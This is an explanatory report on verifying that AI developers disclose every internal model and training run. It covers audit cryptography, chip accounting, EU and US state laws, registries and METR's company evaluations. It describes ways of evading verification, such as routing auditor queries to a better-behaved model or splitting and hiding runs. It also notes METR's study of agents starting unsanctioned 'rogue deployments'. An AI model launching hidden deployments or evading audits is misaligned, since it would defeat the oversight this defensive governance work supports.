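# Verifying That an AI Developer Has Disclosed All of Its Internal Models and Training Runs

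## Why checking the submitted models does not show that the list is complete

An AI model of the kind that runs a chatbot is stored as a file of numbers called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large model has billions of them. To make a model, a developer starts with random weights or those of an earlier model, feeds data through it in batches, and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the outputs. This process is called a training run, and it counts as a single run even if it stops and resumes. During the run, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, many of which are usable models themselves. Running a model to get answers is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

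Training a large model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND, puts the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, at 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP a second. Two thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of that speed for ninety days would perform about 10^25 FLOP.

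An internal model is one that a company has but has not released, whether or not its staff use it. Outsiders have reason to care about these models too, because a model can cause harm without being released. Baker and colleagues mention disinformation farms, cyber attacks and unsafe research, all of which an organisation could run using an unreleased model.

Suppose a law or treaty requires a company (the developer) to tell an outsider (the verifier) about all of its models. Technical papers call the developer the prover. The verifier could be an auditor, a regulator, another state or an international body. The developer gives the verifier a declaration, which is a list of its models, training runs and computing capacity, perhaps in encrypted form.

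A declaration is correct if every entry in it is true. An entry may be false, for instance, because the developer describes a model as weaker than it is. A declaration is complete if it lists everything it should. If a developer declares three models, the verifier can test all three and find that each is what the developer said it was. But if a fourth model is stored on a server elsewhere in the company, the declaration is correct and still incomplete, and the verifier could test the three declared models for a year without learning anything about the fourth.

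Baker and colleagues took this pair of terms from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which faces the same problem with nuclear material. They point out that a verifier could have a perfect set of safety tests and still "be unaware of hidden models that should be tested". Checking the developer's public products does not help much either, because a website or programming interface gives access only to the models the developer has connected to it. A dishonest developer might also recognise the verifier's queries and route them to a better-behaved model.

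### How an audit can test a model without seeing it

There is plenty of work on stronger audits, but most of it addresses secrecy rather than whether the list of models is complete. Developers guard their model weights because anyone who copies them has the model. The verifier also has to keep its test questions secret, since a developer that sees them in advance can train on them.

The basic tool is the cryptographic commitment. A hash function computes a short code from a file of any length. Changing one weight in a model changes the code, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same code. A developer that publishes a model's code has therefore committed to that exact file without revealing it. Some schemes add fresh random numbers so that the code reveals nothing about the contents.

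*Artemis* (2024), a paper on making such proofs more efficient, points out that if the model is hidden, the verifier does not know which model the developer actually used. Commitments address this problem because anything the developer later proves must be about the file behind the published code.

The proving is the job of a zero-knowledge proof, a proof that a statement holds which reveals nothing else. In the usual form there is a function F, a public input and a private input. The developer computes F, publishes the output, and attaches a short proof that it did the computation honestly. The verifier can check the proof without ever seeing the private input. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built an audit system on this principle, and it works roughly as follows:

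1. The developer commits to every item of its training data and posts the codes publicly.
2. A public source of random bits fixes the order in which the data go into training, so that the developer cannot pick a convenient one.
3. The developer trains the model. For each batch of data it produces a proof that the new weights follow from the old weights and the data by the stated procedure.
4. It publishes these proofs with a commitment to the final weights.
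5. An auditor sends in a question in the form of a function F, for example whether the training data contain certain copyrighted works.
6. The developer runs F on the hidden data and weights and returns the answer with another proof. Within that proof it hashes the weights again, which shows that they are the ones it committed to earlier.

Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds. Generating one for a training step on a single image took 47 to 328 seconds with a small image-recognition network, depending on the numerical precision. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues demonstrated the method on such networks and on simple recommender systems, at costs as low as $108 and $10 an audit. The developer still has to reveal the model's architecture. Large language models require much more computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes a scheme for them in which the auditor learns one agreed value but neither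 the weights nor the training data.

The other route relies on hardware. Some processors can set up a sealed compartment whose memory is encrypted and which the machine's operator cannot look into. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses such a compartment as a neutral place for a developer and an auditor to run tests. The compartment starts from a software image that both sides can inspect. The chip signs a measurement of that image with a key that nobody can extract, and both sides check the signature. The developer then sends in its encrypted model, and the auditor sends in its encrypted tests. The compartment runs the tests and releases a single summary result with an attestation, a signed statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the tests. The result and the attestation both go into a public log. Customers can later ask for a similar statement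 with each answer, as evidence that the model replying is the one the auditor tested.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on ordinary processors. It generated 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12. The prototype also requires everyone to trust the hardware maker, in this case Amazon.

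This kind of checking is becoming practical, at least with protected hardware. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) wrote in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that it was unknown whether such hardware could handle models with billions of weights. A 2024 trial between Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used GPT-2, an old public model, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. By August 2026, Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, an auditing research institute, were using software from OpenMined, a non-profit, to test Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside protected graphics chips. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the test prompts.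 The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed a research agreement with OpenMined on such methods, according to NIST's *Announcement*.

### What the guarantee covers

These checks help prevent one kind of cheating, the substitution of one model for another. Tlaie and Farrell worry about a developer that submits a simpler or cleaned-up model for testing, which a hash check catches. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, worry about the reverse, where an auditor certifies one model and the developer then deploys another. An attestation with every answer would catch that. Their prototype addresses the earlier training stage by using a security chip to bind a training run's inputs to the resulting weights, although so far only for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

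None of these checks covers the fourth model. A zero-knowledge audit proves that there is a file *w* that matches the published code *c*, and that F gives the result *y* on *w*. The verifier gets one such statement for each of the three submitted models. Completeness is the claim that every model the developer possesses matches one of the three codes. Because that claim is about all of the developer's models, no computation on the three files can settle it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes audits in which the auditor may ask for an arbitrary function of the committed objects. Even in such an audit, the developer chooses which objects to commit.

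Protected hardware has the same limitation. The attestation covers only the model loaded into the compartment, so the Gemini pilot produced evidence about one version of Gemini.

The developer could make a much stronger commitment by hashing the contents of every disk it owns and proving that these disks hold three models and no others. But the verifier would then need to know that these are all the disks, which is the same completeness problem. No search of the company's premises could rule out one more disk, because disks are small. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, and Baker and colleagues quote a price of $90 for a drive of that size.

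Commitments have some value against omissions once an omitted model surfaces, though they don't help anyone find it. If the fourth model leaks, or an employee brings it to a regulator, its hash will match none of the published codes. The developer then can't pass it off as one of the declared three and would have to argue that it is newer than the declaration. This may deter omissions by a developer that expects leaks.

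### Accounting for the chips instead

One general way around this difficulty is to account for the resources used to make models. A finished model is easy to hide, but making a large one takes a resource that is scarce, bulky and hard to get. If the verifier can establish how much of that resource the developer has and trace all of it to declared work, none is left over for making an undeclared model.

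Verifying that the list is complete is a different research problem from auditing a model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists the two separately, as verifying what computing hardware did and verifying the properties of a model.

Baker and colleagues compare six resources that a verifier could count, judging each by how specific it is to large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up.

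| Resource | Specific to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| High-end AI chips | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Cooling water | No | Varies |

Data and algorithms, like model weights, are hard to track because they fit on a drive. Electricity is the strongest alternative to chips, since AI data centres draw unusually dense power, and large ones often have their own substations or sit next to a power plant. But everybody uses electricity, and a verifier accounting for all of it would have to look into many activities unrelated to AI. Tracing power from a plant to all of its users is also hard, and a developer could spread its chips over many sites to avoid a conspicuous load. Skilled staff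 are scarce, but they do not spend all their time on large models, and others can learn the trade. Chips are the only resource on the list that scores reasonably well in both columns.

The argument supports the view that counting chips would disturb less unrelated activity than counting anything else, but it does not establish that anyone can count them accurately enough. Counting chips could also miss some models, because training and running a model require chips but copying one takes hardly any computation. A developer that bought or stole a finished model would leave no training run to find, and the verifier would have a chance of noticing only if the developer then used the model on a large scale.

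### Four claims to verify

Baker and colleagues turn the idea into four claims that, if all true, imply that the developer did no large-scale computing that breaks the rules. Asking where the fourth model could have come from is the easiest way to see what each claim is for.

The developer may have trained the fourth model under a false description. For example, the declaration might show three months of customer inference when the chips were in fact training that model. Claim 1A, that the developer did the declared work as stated, excludes this.

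The developer may have declared the run and hoped nobody would notice a missing approval or a forbidden dataset. Claim 1B is that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require.

An undisclosed training run may have used chips that the verifier knows about, during hours that the declaration leaves out. Claim 2A is that the known chips ran no large workloads beyond those declared.

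Or the developer may have used chips that the verifier does not know about. Claim 2B is that there are no large numbers of hidden chips, whether in a secret data centre, in an unlisted part of a known one, or spread across many sites under one owner.

Testing the submitted models, with or without cryptography, helps verify claim 1B, the one claim a verifier can drop if it only wants to know whether the list is complete. It still has to check 1A, even though that claim looks like a matter of correctness, because a false entry can hide a missing one. If the verifier accepts the three months of inference without checking, every chip-hour appears accounted for, even though some were used for the undisclosed fourth model.

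A developer with something to hide will use the route that the verifier checks worst. If the verifier would catch a violation nine times in ten on three routes but only two times in ten on the fourth, its chance of catching a careful cheat is about two in ten. There is an exception, because a developer might split a training run, doing half in undeclared hours on known chips and half on hidden chips, so that neither half counts as large. Baker and colleagues, who note this problem, propose setting each check's threshold at half the size that the rules are meant to catch.

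Chip accounting also covers much work unrelated to new models. The same chips train models, serve customers and do scientific computing, so the declaration must cover all of that work, and the verifier must be able to check it. Baker and colleagues see a possible shortcut for rules that concern only development. The verifier could establish how much computing went into development in total, then check only that share. To establish the total, it could, for example, have cloud companies classify the work or lock some chips into small groups that are impractical for training. Elsewhere they are less enthusiastic about sorting work this way. Developers increasingly use models to write training data for other models, which is technically inference but serves development.

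### What is too small to count

The whole scheme is for large-scale work, which Baker and colleagues define as the amount of computation that thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months. They decline to give an exact figure, partly because any exact figure would be arbitrary. A slightly smaller cluster can do the same job in slightly more time.

A verifier cannot set the threshold for unaccounted computing power very low. A hundred high-end gaming cards, which anyone can buy, have about the computing power of 33 H100s, so a verifier that wanted to account for tens of AI chips would have to monitor consumer hardware to make sure that nobody was secretly putting together a hundred gaming cards. Methods that rely on sampling and approximate measurements also cannot tell a small violation from noise.

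Small models, typically for narrow purposes, and modest-scale use of a powerful model fall below the threshold. Baker and colleagues see some merit in this because it limits government overreach, but they also admit that a frontier model may not need to run at scale to be dangerous. A developer can fine-tune a declared model into one that behaves quite differently, often with a tiny fraction of the original computation, and the chip accounts would balance whether or not that variant was on the list. Their treatment of training data has the same limit. A rule covering 90 per cent of a frontier model's data is feasible, but a rule covering all of it may not be, because a developer can add the last few per cent unnoticed with very little computing. Even a perfect account of the chips could therefore show only that no undeclared large training run took place. The threshold may also end up higher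 than thousands of chips, since Baker and colleagues suggest that one in the hundreds of thousands might be more practical.

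## Deciding which models and training runs must be declared

Without rules specifying what a company must declare, a verifier can find undeclared files but cannot tell whether any of them should have been declared. Suppose a company has declared three models, and an inspector finds a fourth set of weights that the company says is an old checkpoint of the third. Whether the declaration was incomplete depends on whether the rules required the company to declare checkpoints.

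An invented company shows how much depends on the wording. In one year it does five things:

- It trains a base model from random weights, using 2 × 10^26 FLOP.
- It turns a copy of the base model into a coding model through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. This takes 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company sells the result.
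- It puts another copy of the base model through different reinforcement learning, using 6 × 10^25 FLOP, to get a model that is good at AI research. Only its own staff use this research model.
- It makes a small model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The base model writes millions of answers (5 × 10^24 FLOP), and a new, smaller network learns from them (2 × 10^25 FLOP). The company sells this model too.
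- It starts training a successor, planned at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and gives up after 5 × 10^25 because the results disappoint. The last checkpoint stays on a disk.

Customers know of two models and the company would probably say it has four, but its disks may hold thousands of checkpoints, many of them good enough to use.

### What should count as an entry

The shortest list names only finished models. Such a list is easy to write and matches how companies talk about their products, but it lets the developer decide when a model is finished. A checkpoint from late in the base model's training may be nearly as capable as the base model itself, and the developer could keep it off the list by calling it unfinished. Listing every checkpoint would prevent this, but there would be too many for a verifier to test them all. A run that saves its weights every hour for ninety days produces 2,160 checkpoints.

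Fine-tuned versions raise the same problem in a worse form. They are worth listing because a little extra training can make a model behave quite differently. There may also be a great many of them, because fine-tuning takes little compute and staff do it for many reasons. A rule could cover only versions whose fine-tuning used more than some fraction of the original training compute, but it would miss versions whose behavior changed a lot after little training.

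One reason to require developers to declare distilled models is that a small model may inherit much of the base model's ability with a fraction of its compute. But developers increasingly use models to write training data, as Baker and colleagues noted, so a rule covering every model that learned from another model's text might cover nearly every model. Merged models, which a developer makes by averaging the weights of two existing models, are an even harder case because merging takes so little computation that no record of chip use would show it. A verifier could therefore hardly enforce a duty to declare every merge. Undeclared merges matter somewhat less if the verifier has access to both parent models, because it can then make and test merges itself.

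There is a stronger case for listing reinforcement-learning runs. The coding model and the research model were trained from the same base model but have quite different skills, and a regulator would learn nothing about either from an entry for the base model alone. Listing these runs reveals some of what the company is working on. It also requires a convention for where one run ends and the next begins, because developers pause these runs, change the scoring and branch off again.

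Failed runs belong on the list even if the leftover checkpoint is harmless. A verifier who adds up the chips' computation will find the 5 × 10^25 FLOP that the abandoned successor used and ask about it. If failures need no entry, a developer can explain any hidden run as a failure. Thousands of separate entries for small experiments would make the important entries hard to find, so the developer could report these experiments on a single line with their total compute and let the verifier pick some to examine. That total would need a limit, because a dishonest developer might split a large run into pieces and hide it on that line.

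A developer can also start from another company's weights and may end up with a model as capable as any it could have trained itself, after a run too small to stand out among the other work on its chips. This is a reason to ask the developer to declare such models. The drawback is some confusion over which company is responsible for declaring the original training, and the developer may not know how much compute the other company used.

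These cases favour making the training run, rather than the model, the basic entry. For each run, the developer would give the parent model or models, the dates, the compute used in that run alone, and a cryptographic commitment to the resulting weights. The developer would list checkpoints under their run, record a failure as a run that ended without a product, and record a merge as an entry with two parents and almost no compute. None of the laws described below requires this much.

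### Compute thresholds and related runs

Legislators have mostly avoided these choices by using a compute threshold. The main thresholds are 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in three US states. Reaching the higher one would take roughly 32,000 H100 chips running for ninety days at 40 per cent of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. That top speed is about 10^15 FLOP a second, half the peak figure that Baker and colleagues give for the chip. A developer can estimate its compute before training starts, and an outsider might be able to check the figure against the chips. But the threshold is a rough proxy for capability, and it becomes less accurate as the compute needed for a given capability falls.

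A threshold needs a rule for adding up related runs, because otherwise a developer could train a model in stages and keep each stage below the threshold. The state laws add up the compute from all the runs in a model's lineage. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The coding model therefore counts as 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP and the research model as 2.6 × 10^26, even though neither reinforcement-learning run comes near the threshold alone.

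Read literally, this also makes every descendant of the base model a frontier model, even one made with a few hours of fine-tuning. SB 53 limits the effect by requiring a new public report only when a developer releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. But each large developer decides which modifications are substantial, and describes how it does so in its own safety framework.

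Adding up compute along a line of descent leaves out the compute used for separate models. A company could train ten unrelated models from random weights at 9 × 10^25 FLOP each, use 9 × 10^26 FLOP in total, and have no frontier model. The sum for a distilled model also leaves out the compute used to train its teacher, because the small model in the example starts from fresh weights and does not modify an existing model.

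A verifier also cannot use these totals to account for chips. The totals for the five models add up to 7.75 × 10^26 FLOP, but the company used only 3.75 × 10^26. The sum is too high because three of the totals include the base model's training. A list used to account for compute has to give each run's own compute as well as the total that decides its legal status.

### The EU AI Act

The EU uses two compute thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or certain kinds of visual output. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which brings extra duties.

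According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, one of the provider's duties is to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and to supply the compute estimate and the method behind it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #27* says the duty may arise before training ends, if the provider can reasonably foresee meeting the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. The AI Act is the only one of the four laws here under which a regulator may learn of a particular model while it is still in training.

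The guidelines, which Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* describes as non-binding, also set out what counts as one model. They count a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run and treat later development by the same provider as part of the same model. The base, coding and research models would therefore count as one model and need one notification. This saves paperwork, but the research model has no entry of its own.

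Another company that modifies the base model is treated differently, because it may become the provider of a separate model if it makes a significant change, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The guidelines presume a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP for the base model. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model beyond this threshold takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If an outside firm had made the coding model with the same 4 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have stayed below the threshold.

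It is debatable whether the Act covers purely internal models. Its duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market. Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, exempts models used purely for internal processes if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The recital also says that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations, which the Commission could cite against a company that claims the exemption for its research model.

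The Act does not require a provider to list all its models. The Commission publishes a list of systemic-risk models, but it can include only those that providers report or the Commission discovers. The Commission would also pursue omissions, and under Article 101 it can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The accompanying Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model before putting it on the market, but this again excludes models that are never put on the market.

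### California, New York and Illinois

Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required US developers to report very large training runs to the federal government until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

State law now supplies some of the definitions. California's SB 53 has applied since the start of 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. All three use the 10^26 threshold and much of the same wording. They define a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun training, a model above the threshold, and a large frontier developer as one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

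SB 53 covers internal models because its definition of a frontier model depends on training, not release. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that addresses internal use and the security of unreleased weights. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

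The law does not require an inventory of models. It requires the company to summarise its assessments, so if the company never assessed the research model, it has nothing to summarise, although it might then be in breach of its own framework. The developer must publish a report on a model only when it deploys that model. The Act defines deploying as making a model available to a third party, but excludes giving it to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation.

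SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A summary that leaves out a dangerous model might break that rule, but a false list would be easier to prosecute than a vague summary. No agency has the job of looking for omissions, though the state's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation.

The revenue test could exempt a company from some duties even if it has the most to declare. A company that releases nothing may have little or no revenue, however much its investors have given it. Unless its affiliates earn enough, it is not a large frontier developer, and California does not require it to provide a framework or summaries of internal use.

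The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, as well as models distilled from them, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that lawmakers then replaced this definition with California's. The small model in the example might have been covered under the old definition, but it is not covered under the new one.

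The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), requires the same internal-use summaries, but on a schedule that a new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to. It also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contact persons. It does not have to name any models, although the company must renew it whenever ownership of "the frontier model" changes.

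The office could probably ask for an inventory of models without a new law. The statement must contain whatever information the office requires, and the office may consider further reporting requirements by regulation.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the law as applying to developers that make their models available in New York. The bill's wording is broader and covers models developed, deployed or operating there, even in part. It therefore covers an internal model trained in New York, but not one trained and used entirely in Texas. The law does not cover firms that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models.

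The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats most of this and also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit. Those two states ask developers to describe how they use third parties, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a self-described policy commitment.

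The Illinois auditor must report on whether the company has substantially complied and on the state of its internal controls. It gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for that, though the company may forbid it to copy or remove anything. There is no list of models for the auditor to confirm. But the framework applies to all of the developer's frontier models, and an auditor can hardly judge whether the company followed it without asking which models those are. The auditor could accept the company's answer or, if conscientious, search for models the company left out.

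| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Internal-only models | Disputable | Covered, through risk summaries from large developers | As in California, if the model has a link to New York | As in California |
| Full list required | No | No | No, but the regulator could probably ask for one | No, but the regulator could probably ask for one |
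| Who checks for omissions | The Commission | Nobody in particular | The new office, with no specific duty to search | An annual auditor from 2028, indirectly |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York and Illinois can also charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement. None of the state penalties is large for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

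### What the company would have to declare

The results below show how the laws apply to the five models. Compute is in units of 10^26 FLOP, and the small model's figure includes the compute the base model used to generate answers for it.

| Model | Own compute | Total with ancestors | EU AI Act | The three states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.0 | 2.0 | Notification | Frontier model, but no public report unless deployed |
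| Coding | 0.4 | 2.4 | Part of the base model | Frontier model with a public report |
| Research | 0.6 | 2.6 | Part of the base model, if covered at all | Frontier model, visible only in confidential risk summaries |
| Small | 0.25 | 0.25 | Separate notification | Below the threshold |
| Abandoned successor | 0.5 | 0.5 | Notification when the company expects to pass 10^25, if it means to market the model | Below the threshold |

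The small model exceeds the EU threshold whether or not its total includes the compute used to generate the base model's answers. Recital 111 of the Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards training compute, so the total should probably include it. The recital does not mention the compute used to train the base model.

In California, a company becomes a frontier developer by starting a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 FLOP, so the abandoned successor's run alone would have been enough to qualify the company. But the run stopped at half of 10^26 FLOP and never produced a frontier model, so most of a frontier developer's duties don't apply to it.

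California's public reports would cover only the coding model. The confidential summaries that officials read might also cover the research model, and the base model if staff use it. The EU could receive notifications for the base model, the small model and the successor. A company that obeys all four laws may therefore still leave gaps in what any one authority knows, and a verifier should not mistake these gaps for cheating.

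California's legislators seem to have recognized part of the difficulty. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model or company is covered.

### Registries

A registry would come closer to an actual list. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed national databases in which developers would enter each qualifying model before public deployment. Each entry would include the model's size, general architecture, training data, hardware, safety test results, and the compute used in training, retraining and later modification. Developers would have to confirm or update their entries twice a year. The fine for failing to register would be a percentage of the company's annual turnover and could far exceed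 $1 million.

The proposal draws on rules in other industries. The EU makes chemical suppliers register every substance they manufacture or import in quantities above one tonne a year, a threshold similar to one based on compute. Under the US programme for dangerous biological agents, inspectors also confirm what laboratories have disclosed, and the government runs background checks on key people.

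The design's main enforcement tool is weak at finding undeclared models. McKernon and colleagues want customers to check that a model is registered before they use it. That would work well against an unregistered commercial product, but the research model has no outside customers, and a model that is never publicly deployed doesn't have to be registered. A version of the design for internal models would have to require registration at the start of training and rely on inspection.

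The proposal would also let developers group models into families and keep full details only for the most capable model on each measured dimension. This would reduce paperwork, but the developer does the measuring, and an internal model with a skill that no benchmark covers could stay in the family without anyone learning of that skill.

A registry is still a form of self-reporting. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) warned that self-reports may be unreliable because companies have growing incentives to obscure their results. It also noted that the European and American rules then had no practical system of spot checks.

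### Commitments made while training runs

A developer could make its list harder to falsify by building it during training. The tool is the cryptographic commitment from the audit schemes described earlier. A full version would work roughly like this:

1. Before a run starts, the developer files an entry with the parent model, the planned compute, and a hash of the starting weights and training program.
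2. Each time the developer saves a checkpoint, it computes the hash and sends it to the verifier, who records the time.
3. Each message also contains the hash of the message before it. Nobody can later remove, insert or reorder an entry without breaking the chain.
4. When the run ends, for whatever reason, the developer files a closing entry.
5. The verifier later picks some checkpoints at random and asks to examine them, perhaps inside protected hardware. Their hashes must match the ones on file.

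The hashes take up almost no space, but keeping the files costs more. For a model with a trillion weights, 2,160 hourly checkpoints fill about 4.3 petabytes, and the drives to hold them would cost about $194,000 at the price Baker and colleagues quote. Saving everything needed to resume training would cost several times as much. Even that is small compared with the cost of a run of 10^26 operations, which New York's original definition paired with a compute cost of more than $100 million.

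Requiring an entry before training is better than accepting a list written in December, mostly because the developer has to commit without hindsight. By December the company knows that its research model turned out to be remarkable and that the successor failed, so it can leave out the first and declare the second. Before training, it has to decide whether to hide the research run without knowing whether the run will produce anything worth hiding. To be sure of concealing its successes, it would have to conceal many of its failures too, leaving all of that computation unexplained.

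Early commitments also make it harder to invent a history. Without them, a dishonest developer asked in December what its chips did in June could describe a failed experiment and create files to support the story. If the developer had to send the verifier hashes of its files in June, the files it produces in December must match those hashes. It could still have prepared false files in June, but it would have had to plan the deception by then and keep the false record consistent with whatever else the verifier could observe.

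They also weaken the excuse that a leaked model is newer than the last declaration. Training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 58 days on 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed. The excuse is therefore plausible if the last declaration is a year old, but it fails if the developer has to register each run before it starts.

None of this forces a developer to register a run. The chain proves that nobody has altered its entries, but if the developer never sends a message for a run, the chain shows no break. A developer could also commit to meaningless files, or to several versions of a run, and later reveal only the convenient ones, so the verifier must be able to demand any file on the chain.

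If every run must be listed before it starts, an inspector can ask which entry covers the job currently running on a cluster, and a missing entry is a violation she can identify on the spot. If the list is not due until, say, December, the staff can simply tell her that the job will be on it.

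## Checking the list inside the company: statements, records and staff

An inspector needs access to the building to ask which entry covers a running job. So far, outsiders who look inside AI companies mostly do so by invitation. The outsider with the most published experience is probably METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access and free use of their models. It assesses risk rather than checking a list, but the question of which models exist comes up repeatedly in its work.

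### What METR took on trust

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The companies also supplied the models' raw reasoning and private information about how staff used and monitored the models. The exercise covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission.

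METR assessed each company as a whole instead of a single model nearing release, as a check for completeness would also have to do. But to confirm that a model was a company's "most capable," METR would have needed to know about the company's other models. Its executive summary says the companies provided the models and describes no search for better ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which calls the access unprecedented, doesn't describe one either. Unless METR made such a search, it relied on the companies to decide which models were most capable.

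The ranking could still be right. METR also learned how each company used AI internally and how fast its models were improving. If staff had been doing their daily work with a much stronger model than the one METR was testing, this information might have conflicted with the ranking. A strong model used by only a few people would have been easier to leave out.

The terms of the exercise also limited what the public could learn from it. Until a company approved the use of its private information in the report, it could withdraw without its participation being made public. A company that did not want to show METR a certain model could therefore have withdrawn, and readers would have seen only the four that stayed. Companies could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions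 about risk. However, METR kept control of the final text. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

METR's earlier work relied on company statements more openly. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it supplemented its own tests with a checklist of assurances from OpenAI about the model and its development. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* reports that this background information let METR reach a more confident judgement than usual. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers reviewed the report.

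A verifier could add one line to a checklist like that: "The attached list includes every training run above this size." A named executive who is in a position to know would sign it. If the list left out such a run, she would have made a false statement and could not say that nobody had asked. The signature would not reveal the hidden run. It would be more useful if the law punished false answers and the executive had to explain how she had checked.

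For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. It acknowledged that for many claims it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that its methods would not work against a developer that set out to game the review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a February 2026 report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

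Of these, documents that already existed are the most useful for testing a list. A developer can write a new answer to fit its declaration, but it would have had to plan ahead to make its older internal memos fit too.

### The exercise of August to October 2026

METR saw far more in its next exercise at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's list of what it received, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, included benchmark scores for internal models, figures for training compute in many areas, spending on AI agents over time, headcounts, internal surveys and about fifteen interviews.

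This produced something close to a partial inventory. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR identified three unreleased models: Model 2, which had finished training in July, Model 3, in August to September, and Model 4, in September to October. It also identified an older model, Unreleased 2022.

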